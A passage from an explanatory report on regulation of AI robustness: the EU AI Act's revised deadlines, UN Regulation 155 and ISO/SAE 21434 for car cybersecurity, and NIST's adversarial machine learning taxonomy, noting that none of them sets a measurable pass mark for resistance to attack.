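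The duty was due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The list leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face check or a bank's selfie check. It also leaves out ordinary household voice assistants. The Act does not apply to London's police, because Britain has left the EU.

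Cars are also largely outside Article 15, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law. The main vehicle rule is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether its protections work. The approval authority then tests a sample of those protections on a vehicle. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider, including forged satellite signals and interference with sensors. The United States does not apply the regulation.

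Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard, to organise this work. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, work out possible routes of attack, and rate each route by how feasible it is and how much harm it could do. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies. Two manufacturers could follow it and reach different conclusions about the same sticker on a sign, especially if one agrees with Gilmer that an attacker would be more likely to knock the sign over.

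NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives developers a common vocabulary but imposes no duties. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and covers evasion, poisoning and prompt injection. It describes the limits of known defences, including the loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

None of these four documents sets a measurable pass mark for resistance to adversarial attack. A useful one would need to specify the kind and size of change, what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get, and how often the complete system may fail over a whole encounter. Laboratories already test liveness detection in a similar way, by counting how many masks or injected videos a product accepts. An officially recognised European standard could set such a mark under the AI Act, because a product that follows one is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.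 Until a standard does so, a maker can report that its system is robust without saying how many printed patterns it was tested on, or whether anyone designed them to defeat it.
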